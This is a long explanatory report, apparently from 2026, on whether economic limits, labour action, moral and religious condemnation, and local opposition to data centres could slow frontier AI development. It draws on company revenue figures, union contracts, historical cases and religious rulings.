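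Differences in accounting make it hard to say whether OpenAI or Anthropic sells more. Anthropic counts the full price of what cloud companies sell on its behalf, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue was $50 billion, not the $70 billion that newspapers widely reported in September. Someone had apparently adjusted the figure upwards to match Anthropic's method. If the adjustment was right, the two companies had about the same revenue, since Anthropic's third-quarter revenue works out at $68 billion a year.

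Estimates of how many businesses use AI depend on which firms are counted and how use is measured. The US Census Bureau, which surveys a sample of about 1.2 million firms of every size, asked in autumn 2025 whether they had used AI to produce goods or services in the previous two weeks, and about 10% said yes. At around the same time, the payments company Ramp found from card and invoice records that roughly 45% of its business customers were paying for AI. Ramp's customers are more likely to be young technology companies, and the Census question left out some uses, such as drafting emails. Payment records also miss employees who use free chatbots. Neither result shows how much a firm spends, which matters more for research budgets. A bank that buys AI for every programmer and a bakery with a single subscription each count as one adopter. Both results are also a year old.

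Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) compares demand for AI output with the industry's capacity to supply it, measuring both in tokens, the fragments of words that language models read and write. To estimate capacity, the researchers supposed that all of the world's newest Nvidia chips at the end of 2025, about 40% of total AI computing power, were running Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese model. They used the speed at which a rack of chips can calculate and move data to work out how long it needs to read a request and write an answer, then corrected the result using 111 real tests. The chips could produce 20 billion tokens a second when requests were short, but only 500 million when each request came with a very long text, as often happens when AI works on software. Capacity was growing by a factor of about 3.4 a year.

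Nobody has a complete count of demand, so these estimates rely on several rough substitutes. Google's token count and an estimate for all providers were both growing about tenfold a year. If every programmer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple do, those programmers alone would need between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. That may be more than the chips could supply for long requests, though there was plenty of capacity for short ones. But if demand grows tenfold a year and supply grows 3.4-fold, even a fivefold surplus disappears in about eighteen months.

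Token counts are a weak guide to paying demand. Google's total probably includes the summaries above search results, which are free, and a token from a small model is much cheaper than one from a large model. Epoch AI also warns that tokens per request have been rising, so a tenfold increase in tokens may mean a much smaller increase in useful work.

Companies' behaviour supports the idea of a compute shortage, at least in the first half of 2026. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that Anthropic made subscribers use up their allowances faster at busy hours, and that OpenAI began closing its video service Sora while use of its coding assistant soared. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion renting compute at short notice, at much higher prices than under long contracts. It would not have done this if it had idle chips. However, most of Anthropic's compute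 goes to research, so the shortage partly reflects its own experiments and not just customer demand.

### When people use AI but developers earn little

OpenAI cut prices aggressively in the third quarter, and Anthropic estimated that lower prices and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million compared with the previous quarter. Epoch AI had predicted that the price of output from large models would rise, as would normally happen in a shortage. Compute can be scarce while its output gets cheaper, because developers keep finding ways to get more answers out of each chip. Competition then forces them to pass much of the saving on to customers.

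Some of that competition comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI found one of them, Kimi K2.6, about as capable as the model OpenAI had released the previous August. Kimi's maker charged $4 per million tokens of output, while OpenAI charged $30 for GPT-5.5, which is a better model. Epoch AI guesses that about half of OpenAI's price was profit after the cost of running the model, and that Kimi's maker sold it close to cost. If those guesses are right, a customer who moves a million tokens of work from GPT-5.5 to Kimi still helps pay for chips, but leaves about $15 less for frontier research. American companies give away open-weight models too. Amazon released one called Ergo in December, and Forlini writes that it was well received in its first days.

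For this reason, AI could spread quickly through the economy while the companies developing the most capable models struggle to fund their research. The risk is greatest for tasks that last year's models already do well, such as summarising a document. For difficult programming or research, a customer may pay several times more for a model that makes fewer mistakes. Frontier developers can therefore keep earning high margins only if they stay ahead, which is one reason they can't easily save money by doing less research.

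Revenue can grow even when prices fall. A developer that halves its price earns the same if customers use twice as much, and Anthropic's customers have increased their use by more than enough to offset its price cuts. The company's revenue rose by $5.4 billion in the third quarter despite losing $600 million to cuts and discounts, so lower prices took away only about a tenth of the growth it would otherwise have had. This calculation assumes that customers would have used just as much at the old prices. Some would probably have used less, so the real loss was smaller.

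Free users cost money to serve, and there are many of them. More than a billion people use AI, but OpenAI has only a little over 100 million paying users. Advertising can bring in income from some free users. OpenAI says its advertising business is "scaling rapidly", but it has not published figures showing whether ads cover the cost of answering these users. If they eventually do, people who would never pay for a chatbot will still help fund new ones, as they have with search engines.

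### Is heavy use just the result of low prices?

Sceptics object that people use AI so much because investors are paying part of the bill, so heavy use doesn't show that customers would pay the full cost. PitchBook (2026), a company that analyses private investments, explains that a price cut can mean either that the seller has become more efficient or that it is accepting a smaller margin to win customers. Outsiders can't tell which from the price alone.

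According to its accounts, Anthropic took in nearly seven times as much as it spent on serving customers in the first half of 2026, so investors were not subsidising the average answer. Some users may still have cost more than they paid, especially heavy users on fixed monthly subscriptions, and Anthropic stopped certain outside programs from drawing on those subscriptions. OpenAI's losses don't show whether its customers pay enough to cover the cost of serving them, because the losses also include the cost of research.

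The objection is stronger when research costs are included. OpenAI's customers may pay enough to cover the cost of generating their answers, but they don't yet pay for developing the next models. If investors stopped funding that development, OpenAI would have to raise prices, earn more from advertising or do less research. Higher prices would show how much of the current demand depends on cheap access, and competition from cheap open-weight models limits how much OpenAI could charge.

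Defenders of the industry reply that the cost of a given task keeps falling, so services that lose money today can become profitable without a price rise. Suppose a task costs $1.50 to serve and the customer pays $1. If better methods cut the cost by two thirds, the same dollar leaves a profit of 50 cents. An expensive model can also be the cheaper choice if it gets more answers right. Harrison Rolfes of PitchBook told Axios (*Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO*, 2026) that Anthropic's Opus 4.8 can cost less per successfully completed task than its rivals, because customers spend less on repeated requests and human checking.

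This reply works well for fixed tasks, but customers keep asking for harder ones. A programmer who used to ask for a single function now has an AI work on a whole program for hours, and the cost of serving that programmer may rise even as each token gets cheaper. Rivals also benefit from most improvements in efficiency, so competition may force a developer to lower prices before it can spend the savings on research.

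## Can workers and unions hold AI back?

Unions have won enforceable limits on how some employers use AI and other automation, most clearly in Hollywood and at American ports. These limits last four to six years, and the technology has kept improving. Workers have more influence over the spread of AI than over its development, because few of them work for the companies that build it.

### How labour action could reach AI development

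Workers can refuse to use AI, bargain over it, strike, or lobby for laws that reserve tasks for people. These actions mainly affect employers who want to use existing systems. If a film studio agrees not to replace its writers with AI, the technology spreads more slowly through film-making, but AI developers continue their research as before.

Lost sales could eventually shrink AI developers' research budgets, but the unions that have bargained hardest over AI represent too few people to have that effect. Hollywood's writers' and actors' unions have around 170,000 members. If their contracts kept studios from spending $200 a month on AI for each member, developers would lose about $410 million a year, or 0.4% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue of $108 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Programmers account for far more AI spending, but few of them belong to unions. Only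 about 6% of all American private-sector employees do.

Workers could also withhold training data, for example by stopping a studio from licensing their scripts to an AI company. Most directly, researchers and engineers could refuse to build a system.

Working close to a frontier developer doesn't by itself give people the power to hold AI back. The News International's *14,000 security workers at OpenAI, Anthropic authorize strike* (2026) describes a September strike vote by guards at the Californian offices of several technology companies. The guards work for outside security firms, and they voted over alleged unfair labour practices. A walkout might have disrupted the offices, but developers train their models in data centres elsewhere.

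Unions also disagree about whether to resist AI. Arria (2026) reports in *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI* that some union leaders who embrace AI face opposition from their own members. The American Federation of Teachers, for instance, agreed in 2025 to open a training academy with money from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic.

### What Hollywood's unions won

The Writers Guild of America went on strike for 148 days in 2023, according to Rutgers University. The main AI protections the guild won, according to the A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract*, are that studios must tell writers when they give them AI-made material and can't force them to use AI tools. The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, struck for 118 days the same year and won rules on consent and pay for digital replicas, which are computer-made copies of a performer's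 face or voice.

Both unions agreed to new four-year contracts in 2026 without striking. The writers' contract runs until May 2030. According to the WGA summary, it keeps the 2023 protections and requires studios to tell the union when they license writers' work to train a commercial AI system. The union can then ask to discuss the licence, including payment, but the new clause doesn't let it block the licence. The actors won a similar clause, which covers only paid licences to outside companies for publicly available systems. These clauses may get writers and actors some money, but they don't stop AI developers from getting the data.

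The actors' contract is arguably the most significant labour agreement on AI in 2026, because it sets detailed rules for replacing people. Its terms appear in the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026). For films that start shooting from July 2027, producers will need an actor's consent before using a replica to dub a performance into another language. They also can't use replicas to get around a strike where the actor would have the right to refuse. The strike rule could matter a good deal in future negotiations, since a studio that could keep filming with replicas would have less reason to settle.

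The union had been expected to seek a "Tilly Tax" on wholly artificial performers, named after the AI-generated actress Tilly Norwood. Producers would have paid into a fund whatever a human actor would have earned. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* reports that the studios rejected the idea. Instead, producers must bargain with the union and show that an artificial performer adds "significant additional value", even compared with a replica of a real actor. The contract doesn't define the phrase, so an arbitrator may have to. The union expects the process to take about a month and hopes that the delay and the risk of damages will deter producers.

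The strikes did not stop AI video from improving. In 2023, video generators mostly made short, silent and visibly distorted clips, and by 2025 the best could produce realistic scenes with matching sound. TheWrap says that studios are experimenting more with AI and that no union could negotiate an outright ban.

### Automation at the ports

Dockworkers have gone further and kept some machines out altogether. The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), which represents dockworkers on the US East and Gulf Coasts, struck for three days in October 2024. Members then approved a contract with a 62% pay rise and protections against automation until September 2030, according to the ILA's *Rank-and-File Members of International Longshoremen’s Association At Atlantic and Gulf Coast Ports* (2025). Little port automation depends on frontier AI models, but the dispute is a good test of how much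 a powerful union can block.

The contract, published by the port employers' alliance USMX, prohibits fully automated terminals and equipment, which it defines as "devoid of human interaction". It also prohibits remotely operated cranes for loading and unloading ships. Employers can introduce other technology that affects staffing only after agreeing terms with the union or going through arbitration. The two sides have 120 days to negotiate locally, a joint committee then has 30 days to resolve what is left, and any remaining dispute must go to arbitration within another 30 days. The arbitrator has 30 days after the hearings to decide. A union can therefore delay such technology by about seven months plus the time the hearings take, but it must accept the arbitrator's decision.

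The strike preserved a ban on full automation that, S&P Global (2023) reported, was already in the previous contract. Under that contract, employers had kept adding partly automated cranes, which move containers by themselves for part of the way. Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* reports that the Port of Virginia planned to add 36 of these to its existing 116. The union won a promise of one extra job per crane, but this still leaves less work for people than conventional cranes would. Labor Notes also points out that employers want automation partly to weaken strikes, so a successful strike can give them more reason to automate.

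On the West Coast, a different union accepted employers' right to automate in 2008. The employers' association, PMA, said in a 2019 letter that this agreement opened the way for two automated terminals in southern California. In 1960, the same union had accepted containers and mechanisation in return for better pay, pensions and guaranteed jobs (Le Trehondat, 2026, *États-Unis : IA sous contrôle syndical*). A researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Fortune (2024) that unions' demands are more about how employers use technology and who bears the cost than about the technology itself.

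Few other workers have as much power as dockworkers, who can stop much of a country's trade within days. When translators or customer-service staff strike, their company can usually move the work to another office or country. East Coast dockworkers also had Donald Trump's support. Transport Topics' *Port Strike Averted as Dockworkers Ratify New Contract* reports that, shortly before he returned to the presidency, he said the savings from automation were nowhere near the harm to workers.

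### Laws that reserve work for people

A law can protect jobs at companies without a union, and it lasts until legislators or officials change it. For about a decade, California's rules kept heavy driverless trucks off its roads. DiFeliciantonio (2026), in *Teamsters sue California over self-driving truck rules*, attributes this partly to unions' objections and notes that no other state had such a ban. The Teamsters union, which represents many truck drivers, wanted a law that would require a human driver even if the ban ended. The state legislature passed such bills in 2023 and 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both.

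California's Department of Motor Vehicles replaced the ban with a permit system in April 2026. The Teamsters sued in August, calling the new rules "an existential threat" to hundreds of thousands of union jobs. The state still approved the first companies for testing, including Aurora and Kodiak (Lockridge 2026, *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules*). Aurora had already begun carrying freight without a driver in Texas in 2025. California's ban kept the trucks out of a large market for years, but their makers could develop them elsewhere.

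Illinois has also reserved therapy for licensed professionals since August 2025, and a company that offers AI therapy there risks a fine of up to $10,000 per violation. Therapists may still use AI for administrative tasks, and people in Illinois can still tell a general-purpose chatbot about their troubles. A developer that loses the right to sell one service in one state can sell the same model for many other purposes. A nationwide ban on using AI to write software would cost developers much more, but it would also give employers a strong reason to move software work abroad.

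### The Luddites and political power

The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1816. Most of them objected to particular uses of machinery that lowered their pay or replaced skilled work. Knitters in the Midlands had worked with knitting frames for generations, but they attacked the frames of employers who made cheap, inferior stockings or hired people without apprenticeships. In Yorkshire the croppers, who trimmed the surface of woollen cloth by hand, wanted to keep out machines that did their job. They had first asked Parliament to enforce a sixteenth-century law against one such machine, the gig mill, but Parliament repealed the law in 1809.

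The government responded to the attacks by sending about 12,000 soldiers to the affected counties, and in 1812 Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death. Seventeen men were hanged at York in January 1813. Some Midlands employers raised wages for a time, but mechanisation continued. E. P. Thompson, in *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963), cites contemporary figures showing that the number of gig mills in Yorkshire rose from 5 to 72 between 1806 and 1817, and the number of mechanical shears from 100 to 1,462. By 1817 about a third of the county's 3,378 croppers had no work.

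The economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey argues in *The Technology Trap* (2019) that the Luddites failed because they lacked political power. Earlier European rulers had often blocked machines because they feared unrest. Britain's government came to fear foreign competition more than unrest, and merchants and manufacturers who gained from machinery had growing influence over its decisions. Acemoglu and Robinson also argue in *Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development* (2000) that people who stand to lose income from a technology want to block it but can't if they lack power. A group that has power and expects to keep it can let the technology in and take a share of the gains. On this view, opposition is most likely to succeed when it comes from powerful groups who fear that the technology will cost them their power.

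One reply is that workers now have much more power than the Luddites did. Most English workers in 1812 couldn't vote, and trade unions were illegal. Today's workers can vote and organise, so the Luddites' defeat is weak evidence about whether workers could win restrictions on AI now. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, similarly criticises some AI risk scenarios for showing societies sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition. But countries still compete in the way Frey describes. An American government that restricts AI to protect jobs has to worry about China, much as the British government worried about its rivals.

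### Will job losses make the opposition larger?

Labour opposition will probably grow if AI puts many more people out of work, but so far the measured losses are small and concentrated among the young. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below their peers'. The Banque de France reported in October 2026 that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but it found no discernible fall in total employment.

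Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 American layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). That is about 5,000 a month, compared with the around 1.7 million people American employers normally lay off or dismiss each month. The count relies on companies' own explanations, and some may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, while others may keep quiet about automation to avoid controversy. It also leaves out people whom companies would have hired if not for AI.

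This pattern makes it hard for unions to respond. A graduate who never gets a first job has no workplace to strike at, and existing staff may not notice when a vacancy goes unfilled. The union for clerical and technical workers at Yale University describes a similar process, which it calls "passive automation". It says AI is shrinking the workforce there without mass layoffs (Deminne, 2026, *Yale clerical workers say automation is eroding their jobs*).

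Some workers are also gaining from AI. Goldman estimated that data centres had raised construction employment 319,000 jobs above trend. That is more than the number of layoffs attributed to AI, though the two figures aren't directly comparable. Construction workers and their unions therefore have a reason to support AI investment even if office workers turn against it.

Opposition could still grow before job losses do. Jedlička argues that people respond to how they interpret a technology as well as to its measured effects, just as depositors who believe a bank will fail can bring it down. Nearly three quarters of Americans under 30 already expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. A photograph in *As AI Threatens Tech Workers, Their Workplaces Become Sites of Class Struggle* (Smith, 2026) shows members of the New York Times Guild rallying in May 2026 for stronger AI protections, along with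 better pay and healthcare. Most private-sector workers have no union, so if their fear grows, it may affect elections more than union contracts.

### Protests inside AI companies

Employees of AI companies have stopped particular projects, though not the development of more capable systems. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google promised not to build AI for weapons and let the contract expire the following year. The Pentagon continued the programme with other contractors, including Palantir, and Google dropped its promise in 2025.

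*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 43 disputes over AI, including protests by technology workers. It found that victories were often partial or reversible and the outcome depended partly on whether the institution had a workable alternative. Google staff campaigned from 2021 against Project Nimbus, a contract to supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. Google kept the contract and fired about 50 employees after sit-ins in 2024.

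Companies also abandon AI systems for reasons unrelated to protest. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) lists employee resistance alongside high costs, poor data, weak performance and legal worries. Staff who object to a system are probably more likely to stop it when managers already doubt that it will work or pay for itself. Frontier models are hard to stop this way because their developers expect to earn a great deal from them.

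The largest staff revolt at a frontier developer was in support of its chief executive. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he returned. He was back within five days. Employees acting together can evidently overrule a board, but these employees did so to keep together a company in which many of them had a financial stake.

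More American technology workers are joining unions and speaking out about AI, according to Mitbestimmungsportal's *US tech workers push back against AI and Big Tech*. To slow AI progress, staff at several frontier developers would have to refuse at about the same time. If staff at only one refused, its competitors would gain ground. Such refusals may also become less effective as AI takes over more of the programming, because developers will need fewer people for the same work. But each remaining engineer will be responsible for more of that work, so it could take fewer of them to cause a serious delay.

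## Could moral or religious condemnation drive away researchers and money?

Some researchers have left frontier developers for moral reasons, but the companies still recruit leading scientists and raise money from investors. Catholic, Southern Baptist and Islamic authorities have asked for limits on AI, not an end to its development.

### Miller's argument

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, argued in a 2023 essay that moral stigma might lead staff at several companies to simultaneously refuse to work on AI, because stigma attaches to a whole profession. He also complained that forecasters took talent and funding for granted.

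Miller expected AI to provoke outrage mainly through unemployment, sex and violence. He thought lawyers, accountants and programmers would probably lose their jobs within 5 to 20 years, and they would be educated, politically active and free to organise. Artificial sexual partners and fake pornography of real people would offend both religious conservatives and feminists. Terrorists or stalkers might use drones or hacked cars to kill. Films and novels have already taught people to fear AI, so such events would only have to give them a real example of what they fear.

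The outrage would then turn into stigma, meaning that people would see AI research as evil and researchers as tainted by it. Miller has something extreme in mind, with parents disowning their children and landlords turning researchers away. The taint would spread to anyone who dealt with them, and it would restrict AI development at four "chokepoints":

- **Talent:** researchers would move to fields such as gaming or cybersecurity, where they could still earn well.
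- **Funding:** investors would avoid AI as many already avoid tobacco and weapons, and companies like Google might have to give up AI to protect their share price.
- **Suppliers:** chip makers, cloud companies, banks and even caterers would refuse the developers' business.
- **Law:** governments would find it easier to ban something that voters already considered evil.

Miller claimed that public sentiment could slow AI much more than even the harshest global regulation. He argued that people can evade a law, but in a stigmatised field their friends and colleagues watch and report them. He also thought that stigma makes laws easier to pass, as he believed it had with human cloning.

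Miller polled his Twitter followers on how likely a strong, organised backlash against AI was in the next 20 years. Of the 1,106 people who chose a likelihood, about 69% put it above 20%. That group includes people who thought a backlash was unlikely, such as those who put it at 25%. Only about 1% of his followers voted, and Miller warned that they did not represent the public. In another of his polls, with 731 votes, attitudes to AI researchers were slightly positive overall.

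Something like the sexual trigger he describes has already occurred. In January 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to generate sexualised images of real women and children. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and xAI restricted the feature. In the same month, xAI announced $20 billion of new funding. Investors did not shun the company, though a single scandal is a weak test of a theory about accumulated outrage.

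### Researchers who leave and researchers who join

Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) reports that at least four senior people left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in one week of February 2026, several of them over ethical concerns. They included Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who published a two-page letter of warning. But CNN (2026) reported that two of xAI's co-founders left within 24 hours of each other for unclear reasons.

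In September Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned over AI systems that improve themselves. His resignation attracted attention well outside the industry. Monte (2026) described it to readers of a Baptist news site in *What are the odds you should worry about AI?*, and a student writer discussed it in the Daily Bruin's *UCLA’s AI company ties come with responsibility. Researchers must reckon with that* (2026). In October Yoshua Bengio (2026), whose research helped found modern AI, published an open letter to the researchers he had trained, urging those who put safety first to leave frontier companies. An appeal from someone they admire may affect researchers more than hostility from strangers.

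But prominent researchers who leave one developer often join another. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that Google lost Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic in the same month. Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines, a start-up she had co-founded, and reportedly rejoined OpenAI to work on self-improving AI, weeks before Coxon resigned over that technology.

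AI developers also attract people from outside the field. Tiku (2026), in *Why tech companies are poaching top economists*, reports that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman won his subject's most prestigious award in July and announced minutes later that he was joining OpenAI's safety division. Google and Anthropic had hired three leading economists since May to study AI's effect on jobs. Tiku links such hiring to public anxiety and political backlash, so criticism of AI has given some academics a reason to join the industry.

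Moral concern can also move researchers between developers without reducing their total number. *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why* (Fore, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants recruits to care about more than money and to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. If some recruits choose Anthropic because they think it is more responsible, the company benefits from the same moral concern that Miller expected to drive researchers out of the field.

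A milder stigma might not drive researchers away, but it could force companies to pay them more. By Epoch AI's estimates, Anthropic spent about $2.9 billion in 2025 on everything except compute. If all of that had been pay, and stigma had raised pay by 20%, the company would have spent an extra $580 million, or about 14% of its budget for research compute. That would have been a substantial expense, but not enough to stop the research. The estimates may leave out shares, which are a large part of researchers' pay.

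Many worried employees stay in their jobs and ask for regulation. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and other companies urged the US government to help develop ways to "deliberately pace" frontier AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). If the government did so, these employees would slow AI more than they could by resigning one at a time.

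People who never apply for these jobs are harder to count. One reader of Miller's essay thought moral scruples were already keeping many talented people out of the field. If so, existing growth trends reflect their absence.

### Investors, suppliers and lawmakers

Moral condemnation has had no visible effect on the total money available to frontier developers. In May 2026, Axios' *How the AI backlash could cost investors* described a Morgan Stanley note on the risks of public anger, but added that investors were still making gains. Anthropic reached a valuation of $965 billion that year, at which selling 1% of the company could have covered all its 2025 spending.

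Ethical investors would therefore have to be very numerous, or persuade many others, for their refusal to invest in AI to matter. Many funds sold as sustainable have also held large stakes in Microsoft and Nvidia, because they mostly screen for issues such as carbon emissions, tobacco and weapons. Some smaller funds may well avoid AI companies on principle, but not enough to stop investment from growing.

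Suppliers have kept selling to developers too. Anthropic has found lenders for its data centres and companies willing to rent it compute at short notice. A boycott by major chip or cloud companies would have attracted attention, though a law firm or caterer could have turned a developer away quietly. At Samsung Electronics, which makes memory chips, workers fought the company for a larger share of its profits. Axios treats the dispute as a preview of how the backlash could develop, but those workers have a reason to want AI sales to continue.

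Luccioni and LaCroix argue that moral panic can even help AI companies. They reason that a product that might destroy civilisation must be very powerful, so predictions of catastrophe advertise it and raise the companies' value. Some investors may think this way, but they can also judge the companies by their revenue growth, and Bengio's warnings are hardly advertising, since he is asking people to quit.

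Opponents have achieved most through the law, which Miller expected to matter less than informal stigma. Luccioni and LaCroix list New York State, San Francisco and Thailand among the places that have temporarily halted data centre construction. Electricity, water and land had a lot to do with these halts. A resident can object to a data centre on those grounds without thinking that AI researchers are evil, so Miller's idea that stigma comes first and law follows doesn't describe these halts well.

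### What religious authorities ask for

Pope Leo XIV set out his main teaching on AI in *Magnifica Humanitas*, released on 25 May 2026. It is an encyclical, one of the Catholic Church's most authoritative kinds of teaching document, as Australian Catholic University's *Pope Leo warns of AI’s risks to humanity in his first encyclical* (2026) explains. Leo criticised the concentration of technological power and systems that reduce people to data or economic functions. He dated the encyclical to the anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's 1891 response to the Industrial Revolution, which defended fair wages and workers' associations but did not call for factories to close.

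*In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* (2026), from the US bishops' conference (USCCB), reports that Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah spoke at the encyclical's launch. Church leaders had by then been meeting technology executives for nearly a decade. The Vatican probably did not want Catholics to shun AI developers, since it let a co-founder of one speak at the launch.

Southern Baptists, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, also chose engagement. The Southern Baptist Convention's *On Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies*, adopted in June 2023, rejects both "uncritical embrace" and "fearful rejection". It asks civic, industry and government leaders to "develop, maintain, regulate, and use" AI with the utmost care. AI doesn't seem to have become a priority for the national body since then. Baptist Message's *Messengers adopt 2026 SBC resolutions*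 (2026) lists 11 resolutions from that June, and the closest to the subject explains why online tools can't replace gathering in church. Concern may be growing locally. The Alabama Baptist's *Pastoral support, AI concerns among 4 resolutions* (2026) reports that the state's Baptists adopted a resolution on AI in November.

The International Islamic Fiqh Academy, a council of jurists within the Organization of Islamic Cooperation, ruled in Doha in May 2025 that Muslims may by default develop and use AI. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Resolution No. 258 (3/26) Artificial Intelligence* (2025) attaches six conditions:

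- the purpose, use, funding and outcomes are lawful;
- the AI brings benefit and prevents harm;
- it does not insult religions or their symbols;
- it protects information, rights and freedoms;
- it does not threaten individuals, society or national security;
- people use it honestly and transparently.

A prohibition might have reduced funding for AI, because Gulf states are large investors in it. Qatar's state fund invested in Anthropic a few months after the ruling. But the fund has also held stakes in conventional banks, whose interest-based lending most Islamic jurists forbid, so a prohibition might not have stopped it from investing.

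Some religious leaders want to stop particular uses of AI. In June 2026 the World Council of Churches joined a call to halt militaries' use of AI, including large language models, to choose and attack targets (World Council of Churches' *WCC signs joint civil society statement on AI in warfare* (2026)). A developer could comply by giving up military contracts and still train more capable models.

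The rabbis of Gur, a large Hasidic Jewish community, went much further. Israel National News reports that they forbade their followers to hold any conversation with AI, even to earn a living. They called AI more dangerous than the unfiltered internet, but permitted supervised use of some tools that only produce an output, such as an image. The journalist Louis Keene reports that ultra-Orthodox leaders met in the United States in January 2026 to plan a communal fast and technical measures, such as blocking text-message access to AI.

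### Which of them can do more than persuade?

The Gur rabbis have the most direct power over their followers, because they also control schools and other institutions that families depend on. But even in strict communities, bans have not kept AI out. Spiriton (2026), in *The Haredim's New, Liberal Friend*, tested a computer with a strict religious filter in the Israeli city of Bnei Brak and got around the restrictions on ChatGPT within minutes. A man from another strict community said that several friends had removed their filters because they made AI less useful for work. Binyamin Chuta, a rabbi who vehemently opposes AI, said that two of his daughters use it in their jobs. Spiriton's one test and handful of interviews show that bans are hard to enforce when people need AI for work, but they can't show how many people obey them.

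The Southern Baptist Convention can't bind its self-governing churches, and the Fiqh Academy can't compel governments, but churches do have money to invest. GuideStone, which manages Southern Baptist pensions, already avoids companies that sell alcohol or tobacco. In 2026 members of the Presbyterian Church (USA) proposed declaring investment in fossil fuels incompatible with its mission (Old First Church's *Caring for Creation at the 2026 General Assembly* (2026)). Churches could also refuse to invest in AI companies, although the sums would be small compared with Anthropic's valuation.

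The Catholic Church also runs hospitals, schools and universities, and can decide what software they buy. Individual believers may also have some legal power to avoid AI at work, since American employers generally have to accommodate religious beliefs unless the cost is substantial. *Conscientious AI objectors* (Sol, 2026) reports that personnel departments were preparing for such requests after the pope's letter. These requests would slow the spread of AI a little but hardly affect its progress.

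### Objections to Miller, and his replies

Critics of the essay replied that AI is too useful for people to shun. Miller answered that the benefits of AGI are speculative, and that people who come to see a technology as evil stop believing in its promise. He also named fields, such as behaviour genetics, that he says had great potential before condemnation held them back. But few people relied on behaviour genetics for daily help at work. Miller's reply is weaker now than it was in 2023, because half of Americans say that AI is good for them personally, and they get that benefit from the same general-purpose models that frontier developers sell.

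High pay is another reason to doubt that researchers would leave, but Miller pointed out that they could earn well elsewhere. He also thought them especially vulnerable to condemnation because they were used to admiration. Pay has since grown, and Anthropic's stock market listing created hundreds of millionaires, according to Fore. The prospect of more shares gives people a reason to stay, but someone who is already rich can afford to resign on principle.

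Stigma may also be too local to slow AI worldwide, because a change in American opinion would not stop developers elsewhere. One reader expected at least one country to treat AGI as a matter of national security. Miller replied that the United States was then the only significant developer of AGI, so its companies could avoid an arms race by stopping. That reply is weaker now that Chinese developers make competitive models and the Chinese public seems to welcome AI. Miller called it an open question whether people could organise moral condemnation globally.

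## Can voters and local opposition stop data centres being built?

Local opponents have blocked some American data centres and delayed many others, but total capacity has kept growing. State governments could slow construction more than local opponents have. In November 2026 voters elected several governors who had promised to pause new projects, and a long pause in Texas alone could delay much of the capacity that companies plan to open in 2028.

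### Why opponents can reach data centres

Boycotts and strikes affect compute indirectly, by leaving a developer with less money to spend on it. A council can limit compute more directly by refusing permission for the data centre that would house the chips.

A large data centre needs cheap land, water, fast fibre connections and a lot of electricity, so companies build where they can get all of these, as the University of Florida explains. Many sites also need new power lines or substations. Local councils usually control land use, state agencies issue environmental permits, and utilities and their regulators control grid connections. Any of these bodies can delay a project. Morgan Stanley warned investors in August 2026 that "Capital alone no longer clears a site", according to Fortune (2026). It advised them to assess political opposition as they would the supply of land, power or labour.

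### What opponents object to

Most stated complaints are about the buildings. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that voters worry about water, electricity and land use, noise from cooling systems and generators, and pressure on local utilities. Critics also point to pollution from new gas generators and to how few people a finished data centre employs.

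Tax breaks are another grievance, especially in Texas, which exempts large data centres from sales tax. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, cites an estimate that the exemption will cost the state about $3.3 billion. An organiser in El Paso told her that rural Texans saw billions going to data centres while officials closed their schools for lack of money.

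Household electricity bills rose at about the time that chatbots appeared and giant data centres began to make the news, which led many people to link the increases to data centres. The timing alone doesn't show that data centres caused them, but the belief has had political effects. In Georgia, where bills had become a central issue, Democrats won control of the commission that regulates utilities for the first time since 1996.

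Some of the hostility is about AI itself. Curi (2026) reports in *Voters deliver "AI earthquake," rebuking tech and billionaires* that Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia used his victory speech to attack technology leaders who warn that AI could cause human extinction while they "dig bunkers for themselves". Representative Greg Casar of Texas has written a bill to pause data centre construction, and he and Senator Bernie Sanders have introduced another to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

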